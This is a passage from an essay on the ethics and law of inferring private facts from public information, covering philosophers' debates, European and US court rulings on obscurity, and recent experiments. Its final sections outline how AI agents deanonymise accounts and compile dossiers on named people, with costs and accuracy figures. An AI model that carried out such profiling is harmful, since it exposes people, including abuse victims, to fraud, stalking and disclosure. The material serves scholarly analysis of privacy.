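Mainz defends an "Inference Principle", which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't realize that being on dialysis means his kidneys have failed, which he doesn't want Tom to know. Tom learned one fact from Smith and the other from a textbook. Mainz asks how combining the two facts could be wrong if learning each of them was not. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which any distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

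Mainz also appeals to freedom of thought. If Tom wrongs Smith by drawing the conclusion, then a person can violate someone's rights just by having a thought, which most philosophers deny.

Rumbold and Wilson accept a good deal of what Mainz finds absurd. They imagine that Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and that he works out her disorder from the stories she tells. If Holmes knows she wants to keep it private, they say, he infringes her right by making any effort to deduce it, even if he never tells anyone. They soften this in several ways:

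- If the conclusion simply strikes him, he has done nothing wrong, because he couldn't have avoided it.
- He has a duty only where he has reason to think that Annabel would want to keep the fact private.
- To infringe a right is not always to violate it. An infringement can be justified overall, as when someone who guesses that his sister has lost her job tells the family so that they can help her.

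Mainz thinks these qualifications do not go far enough. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican. His new neighbour Jones owns one and loves to talk about it, but keeps his politics to himself. Tim knows he won't be able to stop himself inferring how Jones votes. Mainz argues that, on Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim ought to look away when Jones drives up and put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking.

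This is a strong objection to a duty not to draw conclusions, but a much weaker defence of the stranger, who set out to find what he could about Carol. He could have left her alone without giving anything up, whereas Tim would have to avoid his neighbour.

Even if the Inference Principle is true, the stranger may still have done wrong, because the principle covers only information obtained legitimately, and Mainz deliberately leaves open what that requires. He suggests that Tom might have obtained the two facts by deception if he had drawn them out of Smith in order to make the inference, knowing that Smith would object. The stranger deceived nobody, but on Nissenbaum's theory, moving a fact out of its setting can be wrong in itself, in which case he did wrong before he inferred anything. Someone could therefore accept both her theory and the Inference Principle.

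Freedom of thought also protects inferences drawn by a person better than inferences drawn by software. Mainz gives a version of the truck example in which a computer draws the conclusion and Tim only reads the result, so that Mainz's principle doesn't depend on whether thoughts can wrong people. But running a program is an action, and we often hold people responsible for their actions when we wouldn't hold them responsible for their thoughts. Munch argues that if it is wrong to learn a fact about someone with an X-ray device, it is just as wrong to learn it by statistical inference. Mainz suggests that the difference lies in how the person got the starting information, but he doesn't claim to have answered Munch fully.

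A last defense of the stranger is that the wrong lies in how the inference is later used. Mainz allows that Facebook may act wrongly if it uses its inferences to manipulate voters, but holds that making the inferences is innocent. This view fits many cases, including that of Carol's friend at the running club, who guesses about the epilepsy and offers her a lift. Nissenbaum has moved some way toward it, writing that she is increasingly persuaded that her theory needs a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information.

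But combining public facts can probably wrong a person even if nobody acts on the result. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that downloaded everything a person had posted on Twitter or Flickr and mapped where they had been. The map showed clusters around the person's home, workplace and favourite places. If a woman's former husband ran it on her posts every evening and did nothing but look at the map, she would have good reason to feel wronged, even if she had switched on the location tags herself. The diary at the start of this section can't settle the matter, because Thomson would agree that the friend does wrong by opening it. The former husband is a better test, because he looks only at what she made public.

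### Four harder cases

Carol's neighbour remembers the ambulance last June, has noticed that Carol cycles everywhere, and knows the rule about driving after a seizure because her own father had seizures. Nobody in this debate thinks that she wrongs Carol by remembering these facts. If she concluded without trying that Carol has seizures too, Rumbold and Wilson would ask only that she keep it to herself. They quote Jane Jacobs on a New York delicatessen owner who held a dozen of his customers' house keys. People trusted him because he considered it none of his business whom they let in.

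The computer scientist Larry Hunter, whom Nissenbaum quotes, imagined in 1985 that everyone on a street wrote down what they saw from their windows and pooled their notes, which would soon give them a detailed profile of everyone who passed. He thought the record would change how people behaved even if nobody used it, and Nissenbaum thinks pooling notes differs from ordinary looking in more than degree. It is hard to say exactly where gossip turns into surveillance, but the file lasts after a neighbour's memory would have faded. Carol can also see her neighbour and has a fair idea of what the neighbour knows, whereas she can't see who reads the file. Nissenbaum makes the same point about video cameras, which remove the reciprocity people have when they pass in the street. In these respects, an agent's search is much more like the file than like the neighbour.

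Biographers combine facts about people, often without their permission. If reaching conclusions without permission were enough to wrong someone, every unauthorised biography would wrong its subject, which seems too strong. Rumbold and Wilson can avoid part of this result. On their account, a biographer of Annabel may conclude from her letters that she was vain, because that is a judgement of character. If he works out her disorder from the genetic code, he infringes her right and needs a good reason, and readers' curiosity seems a weak one while she is alive. Nissenbaum's approach would start from the purpose of biography. Readers and subjects both expect a biographer to assemble a life from scattered records, so doing so breaks no norm, though printing a living person's medical history might. The third premise therefore needs to be limited to conclusions that the person combining the facts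 had no adequate reason to seek.

The theories disagree more sharply about a journalist who traces an official's hidden assets. She matches a land register to a company's filings and finds that a minister on a modest salary owns a villa through a cousin. The minister wants to keep this private at least as much as Carol does her diagnosis, and the journalist knows it. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, she probably infringes his right to privacy, but with ample justification, like a detective who looks into a suspect's life. Nissenbaum would more likely find no loss of privacy. She notes that voters expect to see how their representatives vote, and that sharing this sacrifices no privacy because the information is going where it should. The same could hold for a minister's property.

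If the minister has a right that the journalist's purpose outweighs, she may use only the facts that purpose requires. If the same search turns up his daughter's visits to a clinic, she should leave them out. Nissenbaum's theory also supports leaving them out, but on the grounds that the norms of politics do not extend to a child's health. Free-speech law may protect the journalist in both cases, but a legal right to publish something does not settle whether publishing it wrongs anyone.

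Someone in the journalist's position, like anyone else, can find it difficult to tell what a person would want to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down. She would regard it as private, but a villager in England might share it without a second thought. They suggest that people should consider whether the subject belongs to a minority with its own norms, and look for clues in how she behaves elsewhere. A dossier contains many such clues. In her review, for example, Carol mentions that she can't drive but doesn't say why. The more an agent gathers about her, the harder it is for its user to claim he had no idea she would mind.

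In the last case, an agent compiles a profile of everyone in Carol's town and saves the file, but no one opens it. Some philosophers define privacy as a limit on others' access to a person, and others as the person's control over that access. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "weak access", in which someone or something acquires the information, from "strong access", in which somebody perceives or understands it. The philosopher Kevin Macnish thinks only strong access affects privacy, so in his view the unread file has not reduced Carol's privacy yet. A control theorist would say that she lost some privacy when the agent saved the file, because she no longer decides who learns of her illness.

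Register and colleagues add that weak access can still do damage if software acts on the file, for instance by rejecting a mortgage application without human review. Solove had a similar concern when he argued, as he recalls on TeachPrivacy, that Kafka's *The Trial* fits the commercial use of personal data better than Orwell's *1984*. He is troubled by a person's helplessness before a large organisation that has a vast dossier on her. Register and colleagues also leave open whether an AI agent could itself have strong access. If it could, the file would already have been read, even if no person had looked at it.

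Hunter's worry about changed behaviour doesn't apply if nobody in the town knows that the file exists, but the townspeople would still have a complaint about risk. Someone who secretly copied every front-door key in the town and left the copies in a drawer would not have entered anyone's house, but he would have made it much easier for whoever opened the drawer to do so. Even someone who thinks that only later use can wrong people should accept this complaint, because the file makes harmful use more likely. How serious the complaint is depends on what the profiles contain, how long the file lasts and who could open it. Deleting the file the next morning would remove most of the risk, though a control theorist would still object that it had existed overnight.

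## Obscurity, and how the law treats facts that are public but hard to find

Before anyone saved a file on everyone in Carol's town, learning about a resident took work, and hardly anyone bothered. This protection is called practical obscurity. It applies to facts that are not secret but take effort to find or to connect to other facts. The phrase entered American law through a brief that the U.S. Department of Justice filed in a Supreme Court case about criminal records.

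### What it costs to look someone up

Someone who investigates people for gain will investigate a given person only if the expected gain is greater than the cost. The expected gain is the amount he would make if he succeeded, multiplied by his chance of succeeding.

Take a fraudster who writes fake letters, each based on a dossier about the recipient. If a letter from an invented epilepsy clinic has one chance in fifty of getting £300 out of Carol, she is worth £6 to him. Here are some invented figures for a town of 30,000 people:

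| Expected gain per person | Number of people | Worth a £500 dossier? | Worth a £2 dossier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| £60 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| £6 | 20,000 | No | Yes |
| £1 | 7,980 | No | No |

If a human investigator charges £500 per dossier, the fraudster orders 20 and makes a profit of £10,000. If an AI agent charges £2, he orders 22,020 and makes a profit of about £216,000. The lower price makes Carol one of his targets, although she has published nothing new and is no richer.

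The number of people exposed rises unevenly as the cost falls. In this town, a fall from £500 to £61 exposes nobody new, but one from £7 to £5 exposes 20,000 more people. Adding £5 to the cost of a £2 dossier would protect those 20,000 again, but not the 2,020 people in the top two rows. A legal penalty also adds to the cost, in proportion to the chance of getting caught.

Some people search for others for reasons besides money. *Brokering Safety*, by Sharma, Kadri and Adler, discusses victims of abuse, who may move house and change their names to escape someone. An abuser may be willing to spend weeks searching, so a small extra expense won't deter him. His victim needs her address to be very hard to find, but data brokers will sell it to him for a few dollars.

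### Criminal records and a census

The Department wrote its brief for *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. The FBI kept "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing each person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. A CBS reporter and a press-freedom group requested the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to anyone unless an exemption applies. A state commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. After three of the four men died, the FBI released their records, but it refused to release any record of the fourth, Charles Medico.

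The reporters argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so Medico had almost no privacy interest in a list of them. All nine justices ruled against them, though two did not join Justice Stevens's main opinion. Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He pointed out that if the facts had been freely available, the government would not have needed to spend money compiling them, and the reporters would not have needed to ask for them. He also reasoned that the Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that a private citizen's criminal history reveals little about that. The Court therefore exempted private citizens' rap sheets from disclosure as a category, whatever the reason for the request.

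This ruling lets an agency withhold a compilation, but it does not stop anyone else from making one, and the reporters could still have collected the records from the courthouses themselves. The reasoning depends partly on how much effort compiling takes, since Stevens asked whether compiling "otherwise hard-to-obtain information" affects privacy. If an AI agent could search every court's records in an afternoon, the information would no longer be hard to obtain, and Medico's privacy interest might seem to disappear when he most needed it protected. But Stevens also relied on the fact that Congress had limited who could see rap sheets, and that 47 states restricted access to similar summaries of their own.

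Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already taken an approach that depends less on effort. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) concerned a compulsory census that asked about religion, main source of income, job, journey to work and housing. The census law also let officials use the answers to correct local registers of residents and pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. The court upheld the questions, on condition that the legislature added safeguards, but struck down these transfers.

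The judges reasoned that computers could combine data from different collections into "partial or practically complete personality profiles". A fact that seems trivial alone can gain new relevance in such a profile, so they held that no data can be assumed insignificant once machines process it. To judge how sensitive a fact is, one has to know what someone could link it to and for what purpose. The judges also feared that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will change how they behave, for instance by staying away from a demonstration.

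The judges derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", which means that people decide, in principle, how others disclose and use their personal data. The right has limits, because people live among others and information about them is also information about their society. The ruling also covered only what the state may do when it compels people to answer, and nobody compelled Carol to write a review.

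### True and public facts in European courts

In 2014, in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales*, the European Court of Justice applied data protection law to facts that a newspaper had lawfully published. A Google search for Mario Costeja González's name returned links to two notices in the newspaper's archive about an auction of property to recover his social security debts. The notices were true and, by the time of the ruling, 16 years old. The court held that he could require Google to remove the links from the results for his name, even though the pages stayed online.

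The judges saw a list of search results as a profile because it gives any internet user a structured overview of someone's life, including facts that would otherwise have been very difficult to connect. The list could therefore intrude on his privacy more than the newspaper's own page did. They held that processing even accurate data can become unlawful if the data is no longer relevant or is excessive for the purpose. He did not have to prove that the links had harmed him. His rights would normally outweigh both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the notices by searching his name, unless he had a role in public life that justified access.

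This remedy restores obscurity without deleting anything, so a reader who knows about the auction can still look for it in the archive. It would not help Carol much because her review and her brother's post do not appear under her full name, which leaves no links to remove.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, decided *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* in 2017. According to the Finnish tax authorities, anyone in Finland may look up what other people earn. In 2002, the newspaper Veropörssi printed the names, incomes and taxable assets of 1.2 million people, sorted by municipality and income. A sister company then let people get a person's tax details by texting the person's name to a number. The Finnish authorities banned both companies from processing the data in this way and on this scale, and the companies complained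 that the ban violated their freedom of expression.

The judges found no violation, by fifteen votes to two. They accepted that the data were accurate and that Finnish law made them public. But they held that publicly accessible data can still concern private life, particularly when someone compiles or publishes them to a degree that people would not normally foresee. Finnish law had also relied on inconvenience to limit access. Members of the public had to visit a local tax office, and nobody could copy the data onto a memory stick. Journalists could obtain digital files, but had to state that they would not publish them as a list. The companies had paid people to copy the records by hand, and could then offer them to anyone for the price of a newspaper or a text message.

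The companies argued that the more names they published, the less they intruded on each person, because each one stood out less. The judges replied that the lists even revealed something about people not on them. The newspaper printed the name of everyone above a certain income, so a reader who couldn't find a neighbour's name could infer that the neighbour earned less.

Inference was central to case C-184/20, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2022. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. One man who had not filed a declaration argued that publishing it would be unlawful. The Lithuanian court hearing his case pointed out that a declaration names the person's spouse or partner, and so could reveal the person's sexual orientation. Under the EU's General Data Protection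 Regulation (GDPR), sexual orientation and health are among the "special categories" of data, which nobody covered by the regulation may process unless a listed exception applies. A partner's name is not normally in a special category.

The European judges held that publishing data from which a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. They reasoned that the extra protection would otherwise lose much of its effect. They also noted that combining the published details would give a particularly detailed picture of people's private lives. The ruling comes close to rejecting Mainz's principle that any inference from legitimately obtained information is innocent, at least for the organisations the regulation covers.

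The same reasoning should cover Carol's diagnosis. The regulation has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" herself, but Carol never made her epilepsy public, and her brother wrote half of the evidence for it. This reasoning is hard to limit, though. A surname can suggest someone's ethnicity and a lunch order can suggest a religion, so almost any data could count as sensitive to a reader who knows enough. In a 2024 case about medicines ordered online, the court said that an inference about health need only be probable, which widens the category further.

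The regulation does not apply to a private person acting for purely personal purposes, so the stranger could argue that it doesn't cover him. A company that supplied his agent could not rely on that exemption. Carol lives in England, which has its own version of the regulation, and EU court rulings made since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts.

The EU may narrow some of this protection. Under the regulation, data are personal if they relate to someone who can be identified by means that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved. Cheaper agents therefore bring more data under the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that each holder of data should consider only the means it is likely to use itself. A website that could not work out who "Carol Y." was might then be free to treat her review as anonymous, even if a stranger with an agent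 could identify her. A leaked draft would also have largely undone the Lithuanian ruling by limiting most special categories to data that directly reveal something sensitive, but the Commission left this out of its published proposal. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

### "Publicly available" information in American states

American state privacy laws generally start from the opposite assumption. California's main privacy law gives people rights to see and delete the personal information that businesses hold about them, but it does not count "publicly available" information as personal. That exemption covers government records, information from widely distributed media, and anything a business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public. It also covers information that someone else passes on, if the person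 it describes did not restrict it to a particular audience. Virginia and many other states have similar exemptions.

If Carol lived in California, all five of her traces would probably be exempt. The exemption depends on whether each fact, taken separately, was public, and the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to Medico's rap sheet.

But an exemption for public facts does not necessarily cover what a business infers from them. In 2022 California's attorney general advised that an inference a business makes to profile a consumer is personal information, even if it came from public records. Under that reading, a business that had worked out Carol's diagnosis would have to tell her if she asked. A federal privacy bill that failed the same year would have exempted inferences from several public sources, unless they revealed something sensitive.

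California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, makes it easier to use the right of deletion against data brokers. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to ask every registered broker to delete their data with a single request on a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and act on them. Deletion makes a person harder to find, because a searcher can no longer simply buy the broker's file. But brokers may keep exempt information, such as voter records and other public documents. The Act applies to businesses that sell data about people they have no direct relationship with, so the developer of an agent that gathers Carol's traces afresh for one user may not be a broker at all. Such an agent also has no stored file to delete.

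### The case for protecting obscurity

The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog has argued for more than a decade that the law should protect obscurity for its own sake. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) argue that internet users protect their privacy through obscurity perhaps more than through anything else, but that courts and lawmakers have largely ignored it because nobody had defined it well. In an essay on the website of Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for internet law, Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger explain that information may be obscure because search engines don't find it, because the writer uses a pseudonym or privacy settings, or because the wording makes sense only to a few people. Carol's review and her brother's post are obscure in this sense, though not to an agent that can reason about what it reads.

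In *On the Right to Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2026) describe three interests that obscurity serves. It lets people speak without fearing that someone will later use everything they say against them. It lets them join a protest without the government recording their opposition in a database. It also lets them form close relationships by choosing what to share and with whom.

Basing the right on these interests helps with the problem in the Medico case. If people deserve obscurity only because information is hard to find, they lose their claim to it once technology makes searching easy. But if their claim is based on needing obscurity to speak, protest and form friendships, easier searching is a reason for the law to protect it.

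Restoring obscurity means making searches harder again. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) propose adding "friction and inefficiency" to government surveillance, through legal procedures such as warrants or technology such as encryption. Similar measures could slow private searches. For example, a race organiser could take down old results or keep them out of search engines.

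Making facts harder to find can protect many people, even if a determined searcher will still get through. A Californian law lets minors delete what they have posted but does not cover copies that other people have reposted. Critics called the law useless because it could not erase the posts that had spread most widely, but it still makes many other posts harder to find, according to an essay at Stanford CIS. In the invented town, an extra £5 per dossier protects 20,000 people and fails to protect 2,020. That is little comfort to someone hiding from an abuser, and the same measure will protect fewer people each year if agents keep getting cheaper.

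### The free-speech objection

In 2000 the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that a right to control information about yourself is really a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. He thinks courts may enforce promises of confidentiality, because the person who made the promise agreed to keep quiet, but nobody who read Carol's review made her such a promise. Volokh also worries that if judges let the state suppress true statements because they are private, legislators will find other true statements to suppress.

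The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed. Data companies compiled the records into reports on individual doctors, which drug companies' sales staff used to tailor their pitches. Vermont banned pharmacies from selling the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, and banned drug companies from using them in marketing. The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. He objected that Vermont had singled out certain speakers and messages, since researchers could still buy the records that sales staff could not use.

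Supporters of privacy law reply that Vermont lost because its law was selective. Kennedy suggested that the state would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure of the records only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances. This leaves room for a broader privacy law, but the reasoning is awkward because it seems to reward a state for restricting more speech.

Another reply is that many compilers aren't trying to tell the public anything. The stranger, for example, says nothing to anyone about Carol. In 2021 an Illinois judge let a lawsuit proceed against Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition system from billions of photographs on the open web. She accepted that free-speech law gave the company's work some protection, but held that Illinois could still require people's consent before a company captured their faceprints. That reasoning might extend to selling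 dossiers, but it would not easily extend to a general right for Carol to stop people from writing about her, where Volokh's argument is much stronger.

European judges disagree about this too. In the Finnish tax case, Judges Sajó and Karakaş dissented, calling the ban a severe form of censorship and noting that the newspaper had gone bankrupt. They could not see how information could be available to the public but unsuitable for publication. The majority of the European Court of Human Rights answered that the companies could still publish tax data, but not in bulk as raw lists. But the dissenters had a good point about the limit, since other Finnish media published the details of 50,000 to 100,000 people a year without trouble, and no law set a maximum number of names.

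### The accountability objection

Obscurity also protects people who have done wrong. In the Finnish case, the campaign group Article 19 and two other organisations argued that publishing personal data from public records can expose misconduct and hold powerful people to account. The Medico case supports their concern. The reporters were investigating a company with alleged links to organised crime and a corrupt congressman, but the Court's rule for private citizens did not take their reasons into account.

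One reply is that obscurity least protects the people whom journalists most need to investigate. A newspaper can justify spending months on a minister with a hidden villa, so making the facts slightly harder to find will not protect him. It could still protect a corrupt parish councillor, because a local paper might have only an afternoon to spend on her. Cheap AI agents would help that paper, as they help fraudsters, by reducing the time needed to find public facts.

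European courts give a more precise answer, which is to publish what bears on someone's public role and omit the rest. Hoppe (2023), in *Anticorruption, Privacy, and (Gay) Family*, describes public disclosure of officials' finances and interests as a cornerstone of integrity rules, and most EU states require it. In the Lithuanian case, the European Court of Justice agreed that fighting corruption is very important and allowed the state to publish officials' business interests and any gift worth more than €150 from someone outside the close family. But it held that the public could learn that an official's partner owned company shares without learning the partner's name, and that Lithuania could not routinely publish a list of the official's transactions above €3,000.

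This compromise makes hidden interests harder for the public to find. The journalist found the minister's villa through a cousin's name. If a declaration says only that "a relative" has an interest, readers have no name to match, and the ethics commission has to find the villa itself. The Lithuanian commission had said that it published the declarations partly because it did not have enough staff to check them all. The judges replied that a shortage of staff cannot justify interfering with people's rights, and that the state must give the commission the means to do its job. If the state doesn't, the partner's privacy is still protected, but the minister will probably keep his villa.

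## What AI agents have found out about people in experiments

How well obscurity still protects someone like Carol depends on how hard it is to find and connect her facts, and on how often the result is right. Researchers have been measuring both since 2023, first with language models that read only the text they were given, and now with agents that search the web themselves.

### Inferring traits from posts

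In 2023 Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, agreed with the answer key about 85% of the time with one guess and 95% with three. It worked only from hints, such as a mention of a hook turn that placed a commuter in Melbourne. The same commuter complains about the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can infer from these details that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50.

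The answer key came from people who had read the same comments, so the 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader, which is not quite the same as how often it was right about the user. A user who pretended to live in Oslo could have fooled both. As Lermen and colleagues note, Staab's team had already observed that models can threaten privacy without exceeding human ability. A skilled investigator would notice the same hints, but models make this much cheaper.

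*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a team of four AI agents that infers a user's traits from their posts without human intervention. One agent, the Strategist, coordinates the others over several rounds as they retrieve posts, infer traits and refine the inferences. The researchers say AutoProfiler works more than 120 times as fast as human profilers, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Lermen and colleagues report that its accuracy is 85% to 92%.

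Thousands of people might match a list of traits such as "a nurse in her forties in Leeds", so the list alone does not identify anyone. Du and colleagues estimated how many people would share a given set of traits, but they searched LinkedIn by hand to find out who a user was.

### Putting names to accounts

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues automated that last step. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts, leaving out names, usernames and anything else that would lead a search straight to the person. The researchers then asked an agent with web search to identify the person from the summary.

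The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

The researchers acknowledge that these users were easy targets. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding their identity, and they probably write more freely about their work than people who are. Two smaller tests on Reddit suggest that the agent's success depends heavily on what people write about. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names, but it identified only nine of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, with one wrong name. Many of the career posts discussed the job in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

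Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on only one group of people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers picked the 33 who discussed their past research, and the agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of these names to be right and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two.

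That is 7% of all the scientists interviewed, or 27% of those the researchers tried to identify. Both figures are uncertain, because the researchers checked the matches by comparing transcripts with academic profiles, and they say nobody can fully verify the accuracy. In an earlier attempt on the same interviews, Tianshi Li tried 24 and identified six of the scientists. The agent gave no name for 22 interviews, in some cases because the model refused the request, so a model that refused less often might have named more people.

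An agent on the open web is hard to study closely, partly because it is unclear how much the search engine contributes to the results. The researchers therefore also built a fixed procedure that uses no web search. It summarises every account, shortlists those most like the target, has a stronger model choose among them, and scores the confidence in that choice. Requiring higher confidence produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

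One experiment used AI to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When the threshold was set so that 90% of the matches were correct, the AI found 55% of the right accounts. When it was set at 99%, the AI found 45%. The method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on Netflix ratings, adapted to jobs and skills, found 0.1% in both cases.

Recall fell slowly as the number of candidate accounts grew. With 1,000 candidates, recall was 68% at 90% precision. With 89,000, it was only 13 percentage points lower, even though the attacker needs about 6.5 more bits of information. The researchers extended this trend in a straight line to 100 million candidates and estimated 27% recall, but that is far beyond the range of their data.

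The models had probably seen Hacker News posts in training, which might have given them an unfair advantage. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%, an improvement that memory alone would not produce.

#### People who post little

The procedure did much worse with people who revealed little information. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in a large general forum and in smaller specialist ones. They treated each user's posts in the two places as two different people's, then tried to match them using only opinions about films. Every user had mentioned at least one film in both places.

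| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Share matched at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Nearly half of the users are in the top row, so the overall figure was only 8.5%. This is somewhat reassuring for people who post rarely, but the test used only their taste in films, and a person with three posts may still mention her town and her job in one of them.

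#### When there may be no match to find

In all the matching tests so far, every target had an account to find. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and a method that searches for one anyway will sometimes match them to a stranger's.

Suppose an employer searches 10,000 people for secret accounts, and only ten of them have one. The method finds six of the ten and wrongly assigns an account to 1% of everyone else. The employer gets six correct matches and about 100 false ones, so the precision is under 6%, even though the method looked excellent when everyone had an account.

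The employer can require more confidence before accepting a match, and Lermen and colleagues estimated how many people could still be matched. They split the comment histories of several thousand Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and added other users who had no second part to find. They concluded that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still correctly match 9% of the targets who had one, and 90% of the matches the attacker accepted would be correct.

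This estimate is much weaker than their other results. In a million searches at that rate, 100 people would have a match and the attacker would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, he could make only one mistake among the other 999,900. The researchers tested 5,000 people who had no match. Even if the test produced no mistakes on those people, the true error rate could easily be one in 10,000, which would mean about 100 mistakes in the million searches and a precision of about 8%.

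The problem is less serious for someone who has good reason to suspect a match. A stranger who reads a review by "Carol Y." in Carol Yates's town starts with much better odds of a match than one in 10,000.

### Starting from a name

Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, giving an agent a person's full name and main employer and asking it to find out everything else it could. They picked their 30 subjects at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference, and all 30 agreed to take part.

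The agent, IcebergExplorer, works in rounds. It searches, discards pages that look irrelevant, extracts facts from the rest, and compares them with those it already has, correcting or deleting older entries where necessary. It then looks for gaps and decides what to search for next. The researchers ran it on several language models, compared it with ordinary chatbots and human experts, and had people check each fact.

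| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
| IcebergExplorer on GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
| IcebergExplorer on GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |
| IcebergExplorer on Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 2 |
| GPT-4o chatbot with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |

Chen and colleagues summarize their result as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under three dollars. Only the GPT-4o version in the table was both that accurate and that fast, and it refused to investigate nine of the 30 people. The Gemini 2.5 Pro version refused to investigate only one and found more, but took slightly longer than the human experts.

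A long profile can also contain many errors despite a high accuracy rate. A profile of 96 facts that is 93% accurate has about seven wrong ones, and GPT-4.1's profiles had about 21 each. The human experts made no mistakes, but they stopped at 15 facts.

A count of facts gives a job title and an illness the same weight. IcebergExplorer's total covers all three tiers that Chen and colleagues define, from facts that a keyword search would find to facts that exist in no single source. Carol would care far more about one fact from the last tier than about 50 from the first. The 60 people the researchers surveyed similarly rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than conclusions drawn from one.

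The agent's information came from the web, not from the models' memory. Without search, GPT-4o gave about four facts per person, none of them correct. The best of the five models tested this way got 7% right.

Academics are among the easiest people for an agent to investigate. Chen and colleagues chose them partly to see how much an agent could find in the worst case, and partly because academic records are easier to check. A researcher publishes under her full name as part of her job. Her papers list her employer and co-authors, her university gives her a web page, and few other people share both her name and her department. Carol, by contrast, has a race result, a rota and a few remarks that don't give her surname. This study gives no reason to think an agent would find 96 facts about her.

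### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

The experiment closest to Carol's situation was published on 1 December 2026 in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues. They built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person, asked the people in the dossiers to judge the results, and hired professional investigators to attempt part of the same work.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes how the agent starts from a name and enough detail to rule out namesakes. It searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, forms guesses about the person, and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute those guesses. About 140 volunteers agreed to let it investigate them. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs,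 and cost about $100 to produce.

The researchers gave the agent no access to closed government or company systems, but the databases included services that search data from past leaks. Paleka and colleagues are right that anyone can query the sources their agent used. However, an address that a hacker stole from a shop is not public in the way that Carol's race result is. Some of the findings may therefore depend more on leaked data than on combining harmless facts.

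#### What the volunteers learned about themselves

In one case, an AI agent estimated when a volunteer's current relationship had started and when an earlier one had ended, and its estimates implied that the two relationships overlapped. The volunteer confirmed that this revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent could infer the affair only by combining the two dates.

Another volunteer found his home address in the dossier, though he believed it was not recorded anywhere online. The agent had worked it out from a clue in his family's email address. A woman was surprised that the agent had connected her to her father, an army officer, because neither had ever written publicly that they were related. A man read in his dossier about the day his father disappeared, which most of his friends don't know about.

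These findings also expose people who never volunteered. The overlapping relationships involved two partners, and Antipov mentions a dossier with information about a relative in a psychiatric institution. A volunteer cannot consent for his relatives, any more than Carol's brother can.

Of the roughly 140 volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and completed a questionnaire. On average, they rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. About 80% found at least one fact they thought would have been extremely hard to discover, and the median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings. About 27% saw a high potential for harm if the information came out.

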